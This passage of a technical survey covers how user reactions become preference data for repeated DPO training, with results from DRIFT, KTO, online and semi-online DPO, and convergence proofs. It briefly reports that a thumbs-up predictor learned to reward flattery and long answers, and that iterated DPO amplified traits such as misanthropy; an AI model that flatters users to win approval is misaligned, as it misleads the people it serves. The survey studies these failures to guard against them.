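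In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore split each message into parts and sort them by their relation to the original request. A "Fix" is something every valid answer needed, such as a factual correction. A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as a cooking analogy. A "Null" offers nothing reliable to learn from. When Qwen3 8B sorted real feedback, 19% of the parts were Fixes, 43% Specs and 38% Nulls. The researchers then trained one add-on to the model to apply Fixes by default, and another to decide when a Spec suits the request.

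This training used distillation and imitation instead of DPO. On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated users, it raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while DPO on comparisons built from the same logs lowered it to 47.8. A second model, Ministral 14B, gained about two points less when Fixes and Specs went through the same add-on. Real users are harder to learn from than simulated ones. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97% of the simulated tasks and 50% of the real ones, and the gain on held-out requests from real users was modest.

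### Pairing a disliked answer with a fresh one

DRIFT uses the complaint mainly to decide which answer to reject. Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models by DPO on the 491 natural comparisons. In each later round, they took about 11,000 answers that had drawn complaints and had the current policy write a new answer to each request. They always treated the new answer as preferred and the old one as rejected. They ended each round with one pass of DPO on these comparisons, with beta at 0.1.

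They compared DRIFT with two other ways of building the pairs. SPIN, an earlier method, treats an answer that satisfied a user as preferred and a fresh sample as rejected. In their version of iterative DPO, the policy writes both answers, but sees the complaint only when writing the preferred one. WildBench scores for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
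| None | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| SPIN (about 4,000 pairs) | 42.9 | 37.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 46.3 | 46.2 |
| DRIFT | 50.6 | 51.7 |

Over five rounds, DRIFT peaked at 52.5 in round four and slipped to 51.2 in round five, while the other two methods peaked in round one. In the runs above, the prompts used to generate DRIFT's new answers included the complaint and an instruction to improve. Without those additions, DRIFT still reached 51.0 in round two, but iterative DPO rose to 49.7, so part of iterative DPO's deficit came from the prompts rather than from how it paired answers.

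No user confirmed that the new answer was better than the old one. Suppose a user dislikes answer B to the letter prompt because it missed the qualification. The starting policy gives A as its next answer 60% of the time, and when it does, DRIFT records A as preferred to B, although most users prefer B. Such errors do less damage when averaged over many samples. While the policy still equals the reference, and if the new answer comes from the original prompt alone, the upward pushes on the policy's own samples cancel out on average, so the first training step only pushes the disliked answer down. DRIFT can therefore teach the policy what to avoid, but what the policy produces instead depends on which answers it already tends to give.

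The assumption that new answers are better was also more likely to hold in these experiments than in a live loop. Users had complained about answers from 2023 versions of ChatGPT, and Qwen2.5 7B already outscored GPT-3.5 Turbo on WildBench by 48.7 to 30.0. In a live loop, the disliked answer would come from the current policy or one just before it, so a new sample might well repeat the mistake.

### Training on single answers

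Another solution changes the loss so that it needs only one answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, compare each rated answer with the policy's average. Write r̂(y) for the implicit reward of answer y, and z for beta times the KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average implicit reward of the policy's own answers. The loss for one rating is

$$w_{+}\,\big[1-\sigma(\hat r(y)-z)\big]\ \text{ if the user liked } y,\qquad w_{-}\,\big[1-\sigma(z-\hat r(y))\big]\ \text{ if not}$$

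where w₊ and w₋ are weights that the developer sets. Training raises a liked answer above the average and pushes a disliked one below it. Raising all sorts of answers indiscriminately achieves little, because z rises too. Sampling enough answers to measure z would be slow, so the researchers estimate it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

The weights matter when one kind of rating is much more common than the other. When there is one liked answer for every ten disliked, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a weight of 10 to 15 on likes and 1 on dislikes. With a weight of 10 on likes, the loss favours raising the probability of any answer that more than one in 11 raters liked.

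This also means that a loop trained with KTO approaches a different policy from the DPO target. DPO's reward gap stops growing once it matches the split among users. With equal weights, KTO instead keeps raising an answer's probability until the gradient fades, whether 60% or 95% of raters like it, though it does so more slowly at 60%.

In the paper's tests, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, as judged by GPT-4. To imitate ratings of single answers, the researchers kept only one answer per prompt from a public dataset, which cut the training data by 72%. Mistral 7B trained with KTO on this reduced data won 63% of comparisons with the dataset's own good answers. Trained with DPO on the full pairs, it won 60%, a difference within the margin of error. Results were mixed when Liu and colleagues applied KTO to real praise and complaints from conversation logs. Mistral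 7B improved, though very little in one case, while Vicuna 7B stayed about level on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench. Some of the praise came from users who had got round the model's safety training.

### Predicting reactions to new answers

A developer with enough ratings can train a classifier to predict them. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the classifier scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a comparison for DPO. This supplies on-policy comparisons even for prompts where users didn't react to the answer. It also reintroduces the reward model that DPO was meant to remove, so the policy can at best converge to giving the answers that the classifier predicts users will rate highly.

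Accurate predictions of users' reactions can still be a poor training target. Across ten past updates, the rate of heart reactions predicted by Han and colleagues' reward model correlated at 0.95 with the rate among live users. But the model mainly captured positive tone, so they advise against using it alone. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar problems in a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning, with models that predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. Users often gave no thumbs-up to clarifying questions but gave one to the final, concrete answer, so the thumbs-up predictor scored long answers higher than questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and goodbyes, so the predictor learned to reward flattery.

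The thumbs-up predictor could also score well by recognising the type of conversation, because approval rates differ between, for example, romantic role play and image generation. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes that error because the conversation is the same, but it doesn't remove errors caused by flattery or length. The developers eventually used the predictors only as extra scores when ranking sampled answers.

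*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* tested ranking with DPO. A general reward model scored 64 answers per prompt, given a summary of the user's past preferences. On a test of fit to the individual user, the trained model won 61.0% of comparisons, against 52.7% when the reward model had no summary. The two trained models were almost equal on AlpacaEval 2, at 77.9% and 77.0%.

### When the users who react are unusual

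All of these methods learn from the people who react. Suppose 10,000 people ask a question that the assistant could answer briefly or at length. Of these, 9,000 are casual users, of whom 70% prefer the short answer and 1% react. The other 1,000 are specialists, of whom 80% prefer the long answer and 20% react.

| | Users | Prefer short | Reactions | For short | For long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
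| Casual users | 9,000 | 6,300 | 90 | 63 | 27 |
| Specialists | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,500 | 290 | 103 | 187 |

Most users (65%) prefer the short answer, but 64% of the reactions favour the long one. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and beta is 0.1, the target policy fitted to these reactions gives the long answer more than 99% of the time. Collecting ten times as many reactions would not change the proportions or correct the mistake.

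If the developer knows the two groups and their reaction rates, weighting can correct this. Each casual user's reaction counts 100 times and each specialist's five times, which restores the true totals of 6,500 and 3,500. But this assumes that, within each group, the people who react have the same tastes as those who don't. Shi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that assumption when they note that their dataset may over-represent complaints, because dissatisfied users are more likely to give feedback. If casual users react mainly when an answer is too short for them, no weighting by group will recover the views of most casual users, who don't react.

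Collecting data from more people helps reduce the influence of heavy users. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from 10. The larger group still included only people who gave feedback.

### Choosing a method

The best way to build comparisons depends mostly on which reactions a product gets and how far its developers can trust a model to infer the rest. If users will tolerate occasionally being asked to choose between two answers, showing answers side by side is the soundest basis for DPO, because it requires the least guessing about which answer they prefer. Showing the pairs to a random sample of users reduces selection bias, though some will decline to choose. Even a small set of these choices is worth collecting to check comparisons built in other ways.

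For writing and coding tools, users' edits are a natural alternative, provided that the developer removes changes based on facts the model could not have known. In a general chat assistant, complaints are the richest source. Rewriting the criticised answer makes sense when the model can fix the fault once someone points it out and the correction would suit everyone with the same request. DRIFT suits developers who have many complaints about an older, weaker model and no stronger model to write the improvements.

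KTO is the natural choice for a product with many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but few paired comparisons, as long as which response most users prefer matters more than how strongly they prefer it. A classifier is worth the added complexity when there are enough reactions to train it but they leave most requests uncovered, and when live tests can reveal that it has started to reward the wrong thing.

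## Running the rounds: fresh answers, labels and the reference model

Once a developer can turn reactions into comparisons, the loop can begin. Published versions of repeated DPO differ in detail but follow the same steps:

1. Choose a starting policy, usually a model that already follows instructions, and keep a copy as the reference model.
2. Draw a batch of prompts.
3. Sample two or more answers to each prompt from the current policy.
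4. Have somebody, or some model, label one answer as preferred and another as rejected.
5. Update the policy by DPO on the new comparisons, with or without older ones.
6. Keep the reference model or replace it with a newer one, then return to step 2.

Iterative DPO usually works through thousands of prompts before returning to step 2, while online DPO may work through only a few dozen. Kim and colleagues call such methods only partly online, and prove that a batched version converges under certain assumptions.

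### Why fresh answers help

A fixed dataset contains comparisons between answers that the improved policy no longer gives. Suppose users ask an assistant to plan a weekend in Lisbon. At first, 10% of its answers are day-by-day itineraries and the rest are general advice. Users much prefer itineraries, but they also care whether an itinerary leaves enough time to get from place to place. An assistant trained on these initial answers quickly learns to write itineraries but learns almost nothing about making them feasible, because only 1% of random pairs contain two itineraries.

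Suppose the developer can collect 900 comparisons. In the offline version, all 900 pairs come from the starting policy. In the batched version, the developer trains after every 300 comparisons, and the share of itineraries rises to 50% after the first batch and 80% after the second. In the continuous version, the policy changes after every few comparisons, and the share rises steadily through 50% and 80% to 90%.

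| Version | Itineraries among sampled answers | Comparisons between two itineraries |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 10% throughout | 9 |
| Three batches | 10%, 50%, 80% | 270 |
| Continuous | Rising from 10% to 90% | About 380 |

Resampling twice gains about 260 useful comparisons, and resampling continuously gains only about 110 more. The growth rates are invented, but this pattern doesn't depend much on them.

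Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, tested the continuous version with an AI labeller in place of users. They trained the extra-small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and had the large version choose between two fresh answers to each prompt. For comparison, they ran offline DPO on existing human preferences. On summaries of Reddit posts, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 training steps, while online DPO's kept rising. Human raters who compared the best version of each preferred online DPO's summaries 64% of the time and offline DPO's 8%, and called the rest ties. Online DPO also won by 59% to 20% on helpful dialogue and by 60% to 4% on harmless dialogue.

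However, the two methods also differed in their labels, which came from humans for offline DPO and from a model for online DPO. Fresh answers gave no advantage when that model was weak. With the extra-small PaLM 2 as labeller, the judge model, Gemini Pro, chose online DPO's summaries over offline DPO's only 36% of the time. With the large labeller, it chose them 82% of the time. Human raters saw little difference between offline DPO (3.46 out of 5) and online DPO with the extra-small labeller (3.41).

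### How often to resample

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the newest policy replaced the one writing the answers. They call the settings between offline and fully online "semi-online". They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 real opening messages from WildChat. A public reward model scored the answers to each message, and each comparison paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. In separate runs on maths problems, an automatic checker marked the answers right or wrong. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o, and accuracy on 500 maths problems.

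| When the answers came from a new policy | Chat | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.0% | 47.4% |
| Never (offline DPO) | 39.4% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 steps | Unstable | 58.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 61.1% | 57.2% |
| Every 5 steps | 58.5% | Not tested |
| Every step (online DPO) | 62.8% | 58.7% |

Occasional resampling gave nearly all of the benefit. In the table, the resampled versions differ less from one another than from offline DPO. However, on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder technical questions, resampling at every step clearly beat resampling every 10 steps, by 50 to 43. Less frequent resampling also saves time, because the computers can generate many answers in parallel while training continues.

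This is encouraging for a live product, where resampling means giving users a new model. But the rounds in these experiments were short. Each chat step used 32 prompts, so resampling every 10 steps meant a new policy after only 320 comparisons. The maths runs are more encouraging, since 100 steps covered up to 6,400 prompts.

The chat runs lasted 1,500 steps, which gave about 48 comparisons for each of the 1,000 prompts. A reward model had to judge the answers, because no user would ask the same question 48 times and compare the answers each time.

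### Who labels the new answers

Many systems described as "online DPO" reintroduce a reward model in step 4, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes one in the standard recipe.

An early example is *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (2023), in which Xu, Lee and colleagues first trained Llama 7B by DPO on 10,000 comparisons from paid annotators. The resulting model wrote four answers to each of 20,000 new prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences picked the best and worst. Training on the old and new comparisons together raised the win rate against OpenAI's Davinci-003, as judged by language models, from 50.2% to 53.6%. Their own alternative to the DPO loss reached 54.7%.

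Guo and colleagues point out that live users could do the labelling instead, but this could require a lot of feedback. In their experiment, the model's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 training steps, which used 256,000 samples. A product that collected 1,000 side-by-side choices a day would need more than eight months to gather that many. Fewer can be enough, since Xu and colleagues improved their model with 10,000 human comparisons, but the time needed to collect labels explains why researchers automate the labelling.

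Labelling fresh answers automatically adds no new evidence about what users think of them. In the Lisbon example, a reward model trained on the 900 offline comparisons could label any number of itinerary pairs, but users would have compared two itineraries only nine times. Guo and colleagues raise the same objection to reward models that stay fixed while the policy changes. In their experiments, online DPO with a fixed reward model as labeller won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the version that PaLM 2 labelled directly.

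A developer can instead retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this for maths in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*. In each round, they used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to check about 7,500 fresh solutions by the policy, which started as Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the reward model on those checks, then used it to select the pairs for DPO. Over three rounds, the policy's average score on four maths benchmarks rose from 56.7 to 62.7, 64.0 and 65.8, and the reward model became better at spotting faulty steps. A developer could do the same with user feedback by collecting a small number of side-by-side choices on the newest answers in each round.

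The form of the label matters too. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Direct Advantage Regression* that AI labellers agreed with people more often when scoring answers than when choosing between two. Their training method, a weighted form of imitation that uses those scores, outperformed the online DPO of Guo and colleagues.

### Separate reward model or implicit reward

A DPO-trained policy contains an implicit reward model, so it could label new answers without a separate network. Researchers still disagree about whether those labels would be accurate.

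Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, made the comparison with a simulated user. They trained a reward model based on Mistral 7B to play this user, and it labelled pairs of answers to prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. From these labels they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model by offline DPO. They also used the same labels, and the same starting model, to train a separate, or explicit, reward model. In iterative DPO, the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, the explicit model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained on the result. Each of the three rounds used a third of the prompts. The simulated user then judged the trained models:

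| Method | Wins against the starting model | Wins against the dataset's preferred answers | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 79% | 48% | 0.9 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53% | 29% | |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78% | 46% | |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84% | 61% | 2.7 hours in total |
| Offline DPO with the explicit model's probabilities | 83% | 53% | 1.6 hours |

The simulated user labelled answers only at the start, so iterative DPO had no more information about the user's preferences than offline DPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the explicit reward model. It was more accurate than the implicit reward every time the two were compared on picking the best and worst of between 2 and 16 new answers. The last row of the table also supports their explanation. The policy in that row trained only on the original answers, but its loss also used the explicit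 model's estimate of how strongly the user preferred each one. This closed most of the gap with iterative DPO on one measure and less than half of it on the other. Some of the benefit that researchers had credited to fresh answers therefore came from the labeller.

Relying on a labeller also makes the loop vulnerable to labelling errors. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the original labels, iterative DPO's win rate against the starting model fell to 17% by the third round, while offline DPO's was 52%.

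One plausible reason for the explicit model's advantage is that it computes one score from its internal representation of the whole answer, whereas the implicit reward adds up changes in the probability of each word. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that implicit rewards depend more on superficial cues in individual words and so tend to generalise worse, especially to unfamiliar data.

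Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, got the opposite result. They trained both kinds of model from the same version of Mistral 7B on the same 60,000 comparisons, then tested them on 500 pairs of the policy's own answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 62.4% for the explicit model and 65.6% for another explicit model trained on 555,000 comparisons.

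The choice of judge may explain part of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues' simulated user was an explicit reward model, which may be easier for another model of the same design to imitate. Chen and colleagues claim an advantage for the implicit reward only when it scores its own policy's answers, and accept that explicit models trained on plentiful data do better across a wider range of tasks. Neither experiment checked the labels against human judgements. A developer choosing between the two should test both on a few hundred choices that users made between recent answers.

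### Bootstrapping from the implicit reward

Chen and colleagues used the implicit reward as the only source of preference labels, in a method they call DICE. It starts with a policy already trained once with DPO. The policy generates 16 answers to each prompt, and the implicit reward scores each answer by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the previous one. The answer with the highest ratio becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer.

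Suppose the first round of DPO on the letter prompt raised B (praise) from 30% to 55%, cut A (the summary) from 60% to 40% and cut C (the missing qualification) from 10% to 5%. B's probability has almost doubled and C's has halved, so B wins the next comparison with C, and training raises B's probability further and lowers C's. If the first users had happened to favour A, the same procedure would have kept raising A's probability, because no user takes part after the first round.

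Even so, the method worked for a while. On AlpacaEval 2, two rounds raised the length-adjusted win rate of Zephyr 7B, a model based on Mistral, from 12.7% to 20.7%, and that of a version of Llama 3 8B from 18.2% to 27.6%. Training Zephyr for two more rounds on the original comparisons instead lowered its win rate to 5.0%. The gains from bootstrapping did not continue beyond three rounds. This fits a method that extracts more from feedback users have already given but cannot show what they think of anything new.

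### Longer answers every round

Human and AI labellers often favour long answers, and repeated training rounds make this problem worse. One round teaches the policy to write longer answers, and the next round's comparisons start from those.

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds on OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. A reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings labelled the answers. After ordinary iterative DPO, the model's answers were almost three times as long as GPT-4's and padded with repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning. It won 57.6% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with GPT-4, but 45.5% after adjustment for length.

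Their remedy adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l+\alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

Here r̂ is again the implicit reward, |y| is an answer's length in words and word fragments, and α is 0.02. If the preferred answer is 100 units longer than the other, the loss counts it as 2 points ahead at the start of training, which lowers the weight on that comparison from 0.50 to 0.12. If the preferred answer is 100 units shorter, the weight rises to 0.88. The policy therefore learns mainly from comparisons in which the preferred answer was not the longer one.

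With this penalty in the second and third rounds, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 17.7% before training to 29.4%, 42.1% and 50.5% after the three successive rounds, and answers stayed about as long as GPT-4's. Extra passes through the first round's comparisons added almost nothing, which again suggests that new comparisons are valuable. The model lost some ability elsewhere, with its score on a school maths test falling from 72.0 to 65.8.

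Chen and colleagues applied their correction to the labels instead of the loss. They subtracted a small amount from the implicit reward for every character, which cut the average difference in length between preferred and rejected answers from 1,031 characters to 21. Both corrections assume that the developer knows how long answers should be. If users want more detail, a length penalty moves the policy away from their preferences.

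### Where the published labels came from

None of the experiments in this section collected new labels from live users:

| Experiment | Source of the labels | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Paid annotators, then a reward model | Language models |
| Guo and colleagues | PaLM 2 | Human raters and Gemini Pro |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings | GPT-4 |
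| Tu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 and a reward model | Maths benchmarks |
| Chen and colleagues | The policy's own implicit reward | GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Reward model for chat, automatic checker for maths | GPT-4, GPT-4o and maths benchmarks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated user, then a reward model | The simulated user |

Lanchantin and colleagues came closest to a live product because they used real chat prompts, but the people who wrote those prompts never saw the new answers. These experiments show that repeated DPO can move a policy towards whatever the labeller favours.

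### Prompts and old comparisons

Rounds improve the policy on the kinds of prompt they include and can damage it on others. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on chat prompts alone, accuracy on the 500 maths problems fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and maths prompts raised it to 57.3% with no loss on AlpacaEval 2. In a live loop, users choose the prompts, so the developer may have to add rare but important ones.

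*Random Is Hard to Beat*, a 2026 paper, compares ways of selecting pairs for online DPO when the number of labels is fixed, using AI judges. It finds that trying to pick the most informative pairs does not reliably outperform choosing at random. Random selection also keeps the comparisons representative of what the policy writes.

Developers also have to decide whether to keep using comparisons from earlier rounds. Xu and colleagues kept theirs, while Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained each round only on the latest batch. Chen and colleagues tried five mixtures of old and new comparisons with Zephyr and got the best result from half of each. Their old comparisons had more reliable labels, but only the new ones used the policy's own current answers. When users label the new answers themselves, developers have less reason to rely on old comparisons.

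### Which reference model to use

The simplest choice is to keep the starting model as the reference in every round, as Guo and colleagues did. Beta then limits how far the policy can move in total, and the target policy stays the same from round to round as long as the scores do.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, instead used the previous round's policy as the new reference. Beta then limits only how far the policy moves within each round, and these movements add up. If every round reached its target exactly, three rounds at a beta of 0.5 would have the same effect as one round at 0.17, and the policy for the letter prompt would give B 99.5% of the time instead of 78%. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that when faulty labels have distorted one round's policy, using that policy as the next reference builds the distortion into the next objective.

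A compromise is to let the reference follow the policy slowly, as a moving average of past policies or as a mixture of the starting model and the current one. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses the mixture with a setting that runs from 0 (a fixed reference) to 1 (the current policy), and finds rotation under cyclic preferences at some settings.

In practice, whether it is better to fix or update the reference model seems to depend on the task. Lanchantin and colleagues kept it fixed for chat. For maths, a fixed reference made answers more likely to become so short that performance suffered, so they updated the reference whenever they resampled.

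A developer must also decide which model each round of training starts from. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes a test in which every cycle of DPO labelled the answers of the latest version of Qwen3 4B as preferred over those of the initial model, whatever they contained. Traits such as misanthropy could grow stronger when each cycle continued from the latest version, but not when each cycle restarted from the initial model. Xu and colleagues also restarted, beginning their second round from the imitation-trained model. Restarting keeps accidental traits from building up over successive rounds, but it also discards what the policy learned from earlier users, so the developer has to keep those users' comparisons and train on them again.

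## When repeated rounds provably reach the users' preferences

Theory can show how far the policy is from the target policy if its assumptions hold, whereas the rising win rates in the published experiments don't. In the strongest positive result so far, Kim and colleagues prove that ordinary rounds of DPO approach the target policy. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a limit set by the number of comparisons per round. The proof depends on how coverage changes as the policy improves.

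### Coverage as a number

Suppose users ask how to fix a dripping tap, and the assistant can only explain the repair or recommend a plumber. At first, it explains the repair 1% of the time, but users prefer the explanation about 61% of the time. With beta at 0.1, this preference multiplies the odds of an explanation by 99, so the target policy explains the repair half the time.

A pair of sampled answers is informative only if it contains one of each kind. The starting policy produces such pairs 2% of the time, and the target policy would produce them 50% of the time, or 25 times as often. This ratio is the starting policy's coverage. Its ideal value is 1, and larger values are worse.

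A real model can give far more than two answers, so Kim and colleagues describe each answer by a list of numerical features. They compare how much those features vary among the target policy's answers and among the current policy's. Coverage is the ratio of these two amounts for the combination of features where the current policy's variation is smallest relative to the target's.

### Why one round helps the next

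Now run the loop on the tap question with 10,000 comparisons per round. Each round trains on the latest batch only and keeps the starting model as the reference. Because users' votes vary by chance, the last column of the table gives a range, which contains the result about two times in three. Each later row starts from the bottom of the previous range. (The top would give the same coverage.)

| Round | Explanations before | Coverage | Informative comparisons | Explanations after |
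|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 25 | About 200 | 19–81% |
| 2 | 19% | 1.6 | About 3,100 | 41–59% |
| 3 | 41% | 1.0 | About 4,800 | 43–57% |

The first round gives only a very rough estimate, but a policy anywhere within the estimate's error range produces at least 15 times as many informative pairs as the starting policy did, so the second round's estimate is much more accurate. By the third round, coverage is almost perfect, and only a larger batch would reduce the error much further. The loop uses 30,000 comparisons in total, while an offline learner would need about 240,000 from the starting policy to match the third round's precision.

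The first batch has to be large enough for this to work. With only 1,000 comparisons, about 20 would be informative. If at least 12 of those 20 votes went against the explanation, which has a 4% chance of happening, training would cut its share to 0.02% or less. The next 1,000 comparisons would probably contain no informative pair, so nothing would correct the mistake.

### The theorem and the offline limit

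Kim and colleagues prove the general version for a simplified language model, in which training adjusts one weight per feature. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's weights and the target policy's after $k$ rounds, and let $R$ be the largest distance possible at the start. $C(r)$ is the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$ of the target, and $n$ is the number of comparisons in each round. With high probability,

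$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{C(r_k)}{\beta^2\, n}$$

where ≲ means "at most, leaving out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the features". A policy closer to the target has better coverage, which makes the next distance smaller still.

The main theorem applies this step repeatedly. Suppose beta is about 1/R, which amounts to assuming that scores stay within a limited range, and that $n$ is larger than some multiple of $C(R)$. Then, after $K$ rounds,

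$$\text{KL}(\pi_K\,\|\,\pi^*)\;\le\; r_K^2\;\lesssim\;\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{n},\;R^2\eta^{2K}\right)$$

with high probability. Here η is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller η requires a larger batch. If η is one half, each round halves the limit on the distance, which is the exponential rate. The term R²/n is the error that remains however many rounds follow.

For offline learning, they prove a lower bound on the error. They construct a starting policy that rarely gives some of the answers that matter, and show that no method, including DPO, can guarantee a squared error below about $C(R)/n$ from pairs sampled from that policy. This is a worst case, and an ordinary dataset may be easier to learn from.

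To bring the distance down to ε, the two approaches therefore need roughly

$$\text{offline: } \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\qquad \text{on-policy: } \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

comparisons. Take a coverage of 1,000, a radius R of 3 and a target error of 0.1. Offline learning needs 1,000/0.01, or 100,000 comparisons. On-policy DPO needs the larger of 900 and 1,000 × ln 30, or about 3,400, which is three or four rounds of 1,000. If the target error is 0.01, the figures become 10 million and 90,000. Offline learning pays for poor coverage and for precision multiplied together, while on-policy learning pays for them separately.

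These numbers are useful for seeing how the bounds grow, but not for planning a product. The formula for the one-round bound omits a constant that is about 2,800 when beta is 1/R.

Kim and colleagues show that the middle rounds of data collection can be small if coverage worsens faster than the square of the distance. The first round has to be large because coverage is poor, and the last has to be large because precision requires many comparisons.

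### Finding the favourite answer is easier

Matching all the target policy's probabilities takes more data than finding the answer that users like best. In the tap example, the share of explanations could be anywhere from 19% to 81% after the first round, but that round's 200 informative votes have a 99.9% chance of showing that users favour the explanation.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves a general version for a system that always picks the answer with the highest learned score. The system's expected loss, compared with picking the truly best answer, falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, even offline. In an online loop, its total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however long the loop runs. The online result also holds for DPO with a fixed reference.

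The proof requires the best answer to every prompt to be ahead of all the others by a clear margin. This is unlikely to hold for language, where almost any good answer has paraphrases that users would like just as much. A chat assistant also normally samples its answers instead of ranking them all and giving the top one, so its users would not get the full benefit.

### Language-model experiments

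Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on two tasks. In the first, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model summarised Reddit posts, and a larger reward model labelled two fresh answers to each prompt in each of five rounds. The offline version made five passes over the comparisons from the first round, so both versions started with the same data and labeller. This comparison is fairer than Guo and colleagues', where the labellers differed. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy version kept improving, while the offline version levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

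In the second task, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered general chat prompts from UltraFeedback, with beta at 0.05 and another reward model as labeller. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on school maths problems:

| Training | Win rate, length-adjusted | Win rate, unadjusted | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.4% | 75.9% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% | 41.2% | 76.5% |
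| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.6% | 76.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% | 41.0% | 77.4% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% | 43.5% | 77.3% |

The length-adjusted gains shrink from round to round (7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 points), as they would if the policy were approaching a limit. But three rounds are too few to establish an exponential rate, and a win rate does not measure distance from the target policy. The experiments support the advice to use fresh answers more strongly than they support the explanation based on coverage.

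### Which pairs to compare

In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) study how the choice of answer pairs affects how fast training converges when the developer has unlimited comparisons. They measure error as the difference between the gap in two answers' true scores and the gap in their implicit rewards. If both answers are drawn uniformly from all possible answers, this error is at most $0.588^T$ after $T$ training steps. Mathematicians call this linear convergence, and it is the same kind of exponential decline that Kim and colleagues prove.

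A mixed sampler converges much faster than a uniform one. Its error after $T$ steps is at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$, which is quadratic convergence: each step roughly squares the error. After five steps, the error is at most 0.07 with the uniform sampler and 0.0000002 with the mixed sampler.

The mixed sampler combines uniform pairs with pairs in which training has made one answer more likely and the other less likely. The logistic function in the DPO loss is steepest when two answers have equal scores and flattens as the gap between them grows, so the same error in the gap produces a weaker correction when the gap is large. The extra pairs even out the corrections by sampling larger gaps more often. A pair with a score gap of 1, for example, should be sampled 27% more often than a tied pair.

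With limited data, each training step is noisy, and the proven rate for the mixed sampler drops from quadratic to linear, down to a floor set by the noise. The measured benefit was accordingly small. Shi, Zhou and Du ran three rounds on two sets of prompts, with one reward model as both labeller and judge. These are the win rates against the starting model on test prompts:

| Sampler | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
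|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| On-policy DPO | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One answer from the policy, one from the reference | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

On the second set, the mixed sampler's lead over on-policy DPO is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On both sets, switching from offline to on-policy DPO made more difference than refining the on-policy sampler.

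*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves convergence in a simpler model, where each answer is a single number and users prefer answers closer to an ideal value. Each round uses the previous policy as its reference. After $t$ rounds, the policy's average error is β/(β + 2tv) of its starting value, where v is the starting variance of the answers. If β is twice that variance, half the error remains after one round and one eleventh after ten, which is much slower than exponential decline. The variance also shrinks towards zero, so the policy ends up giving only the best answer, whereas a fixed reference would have kept some variety.

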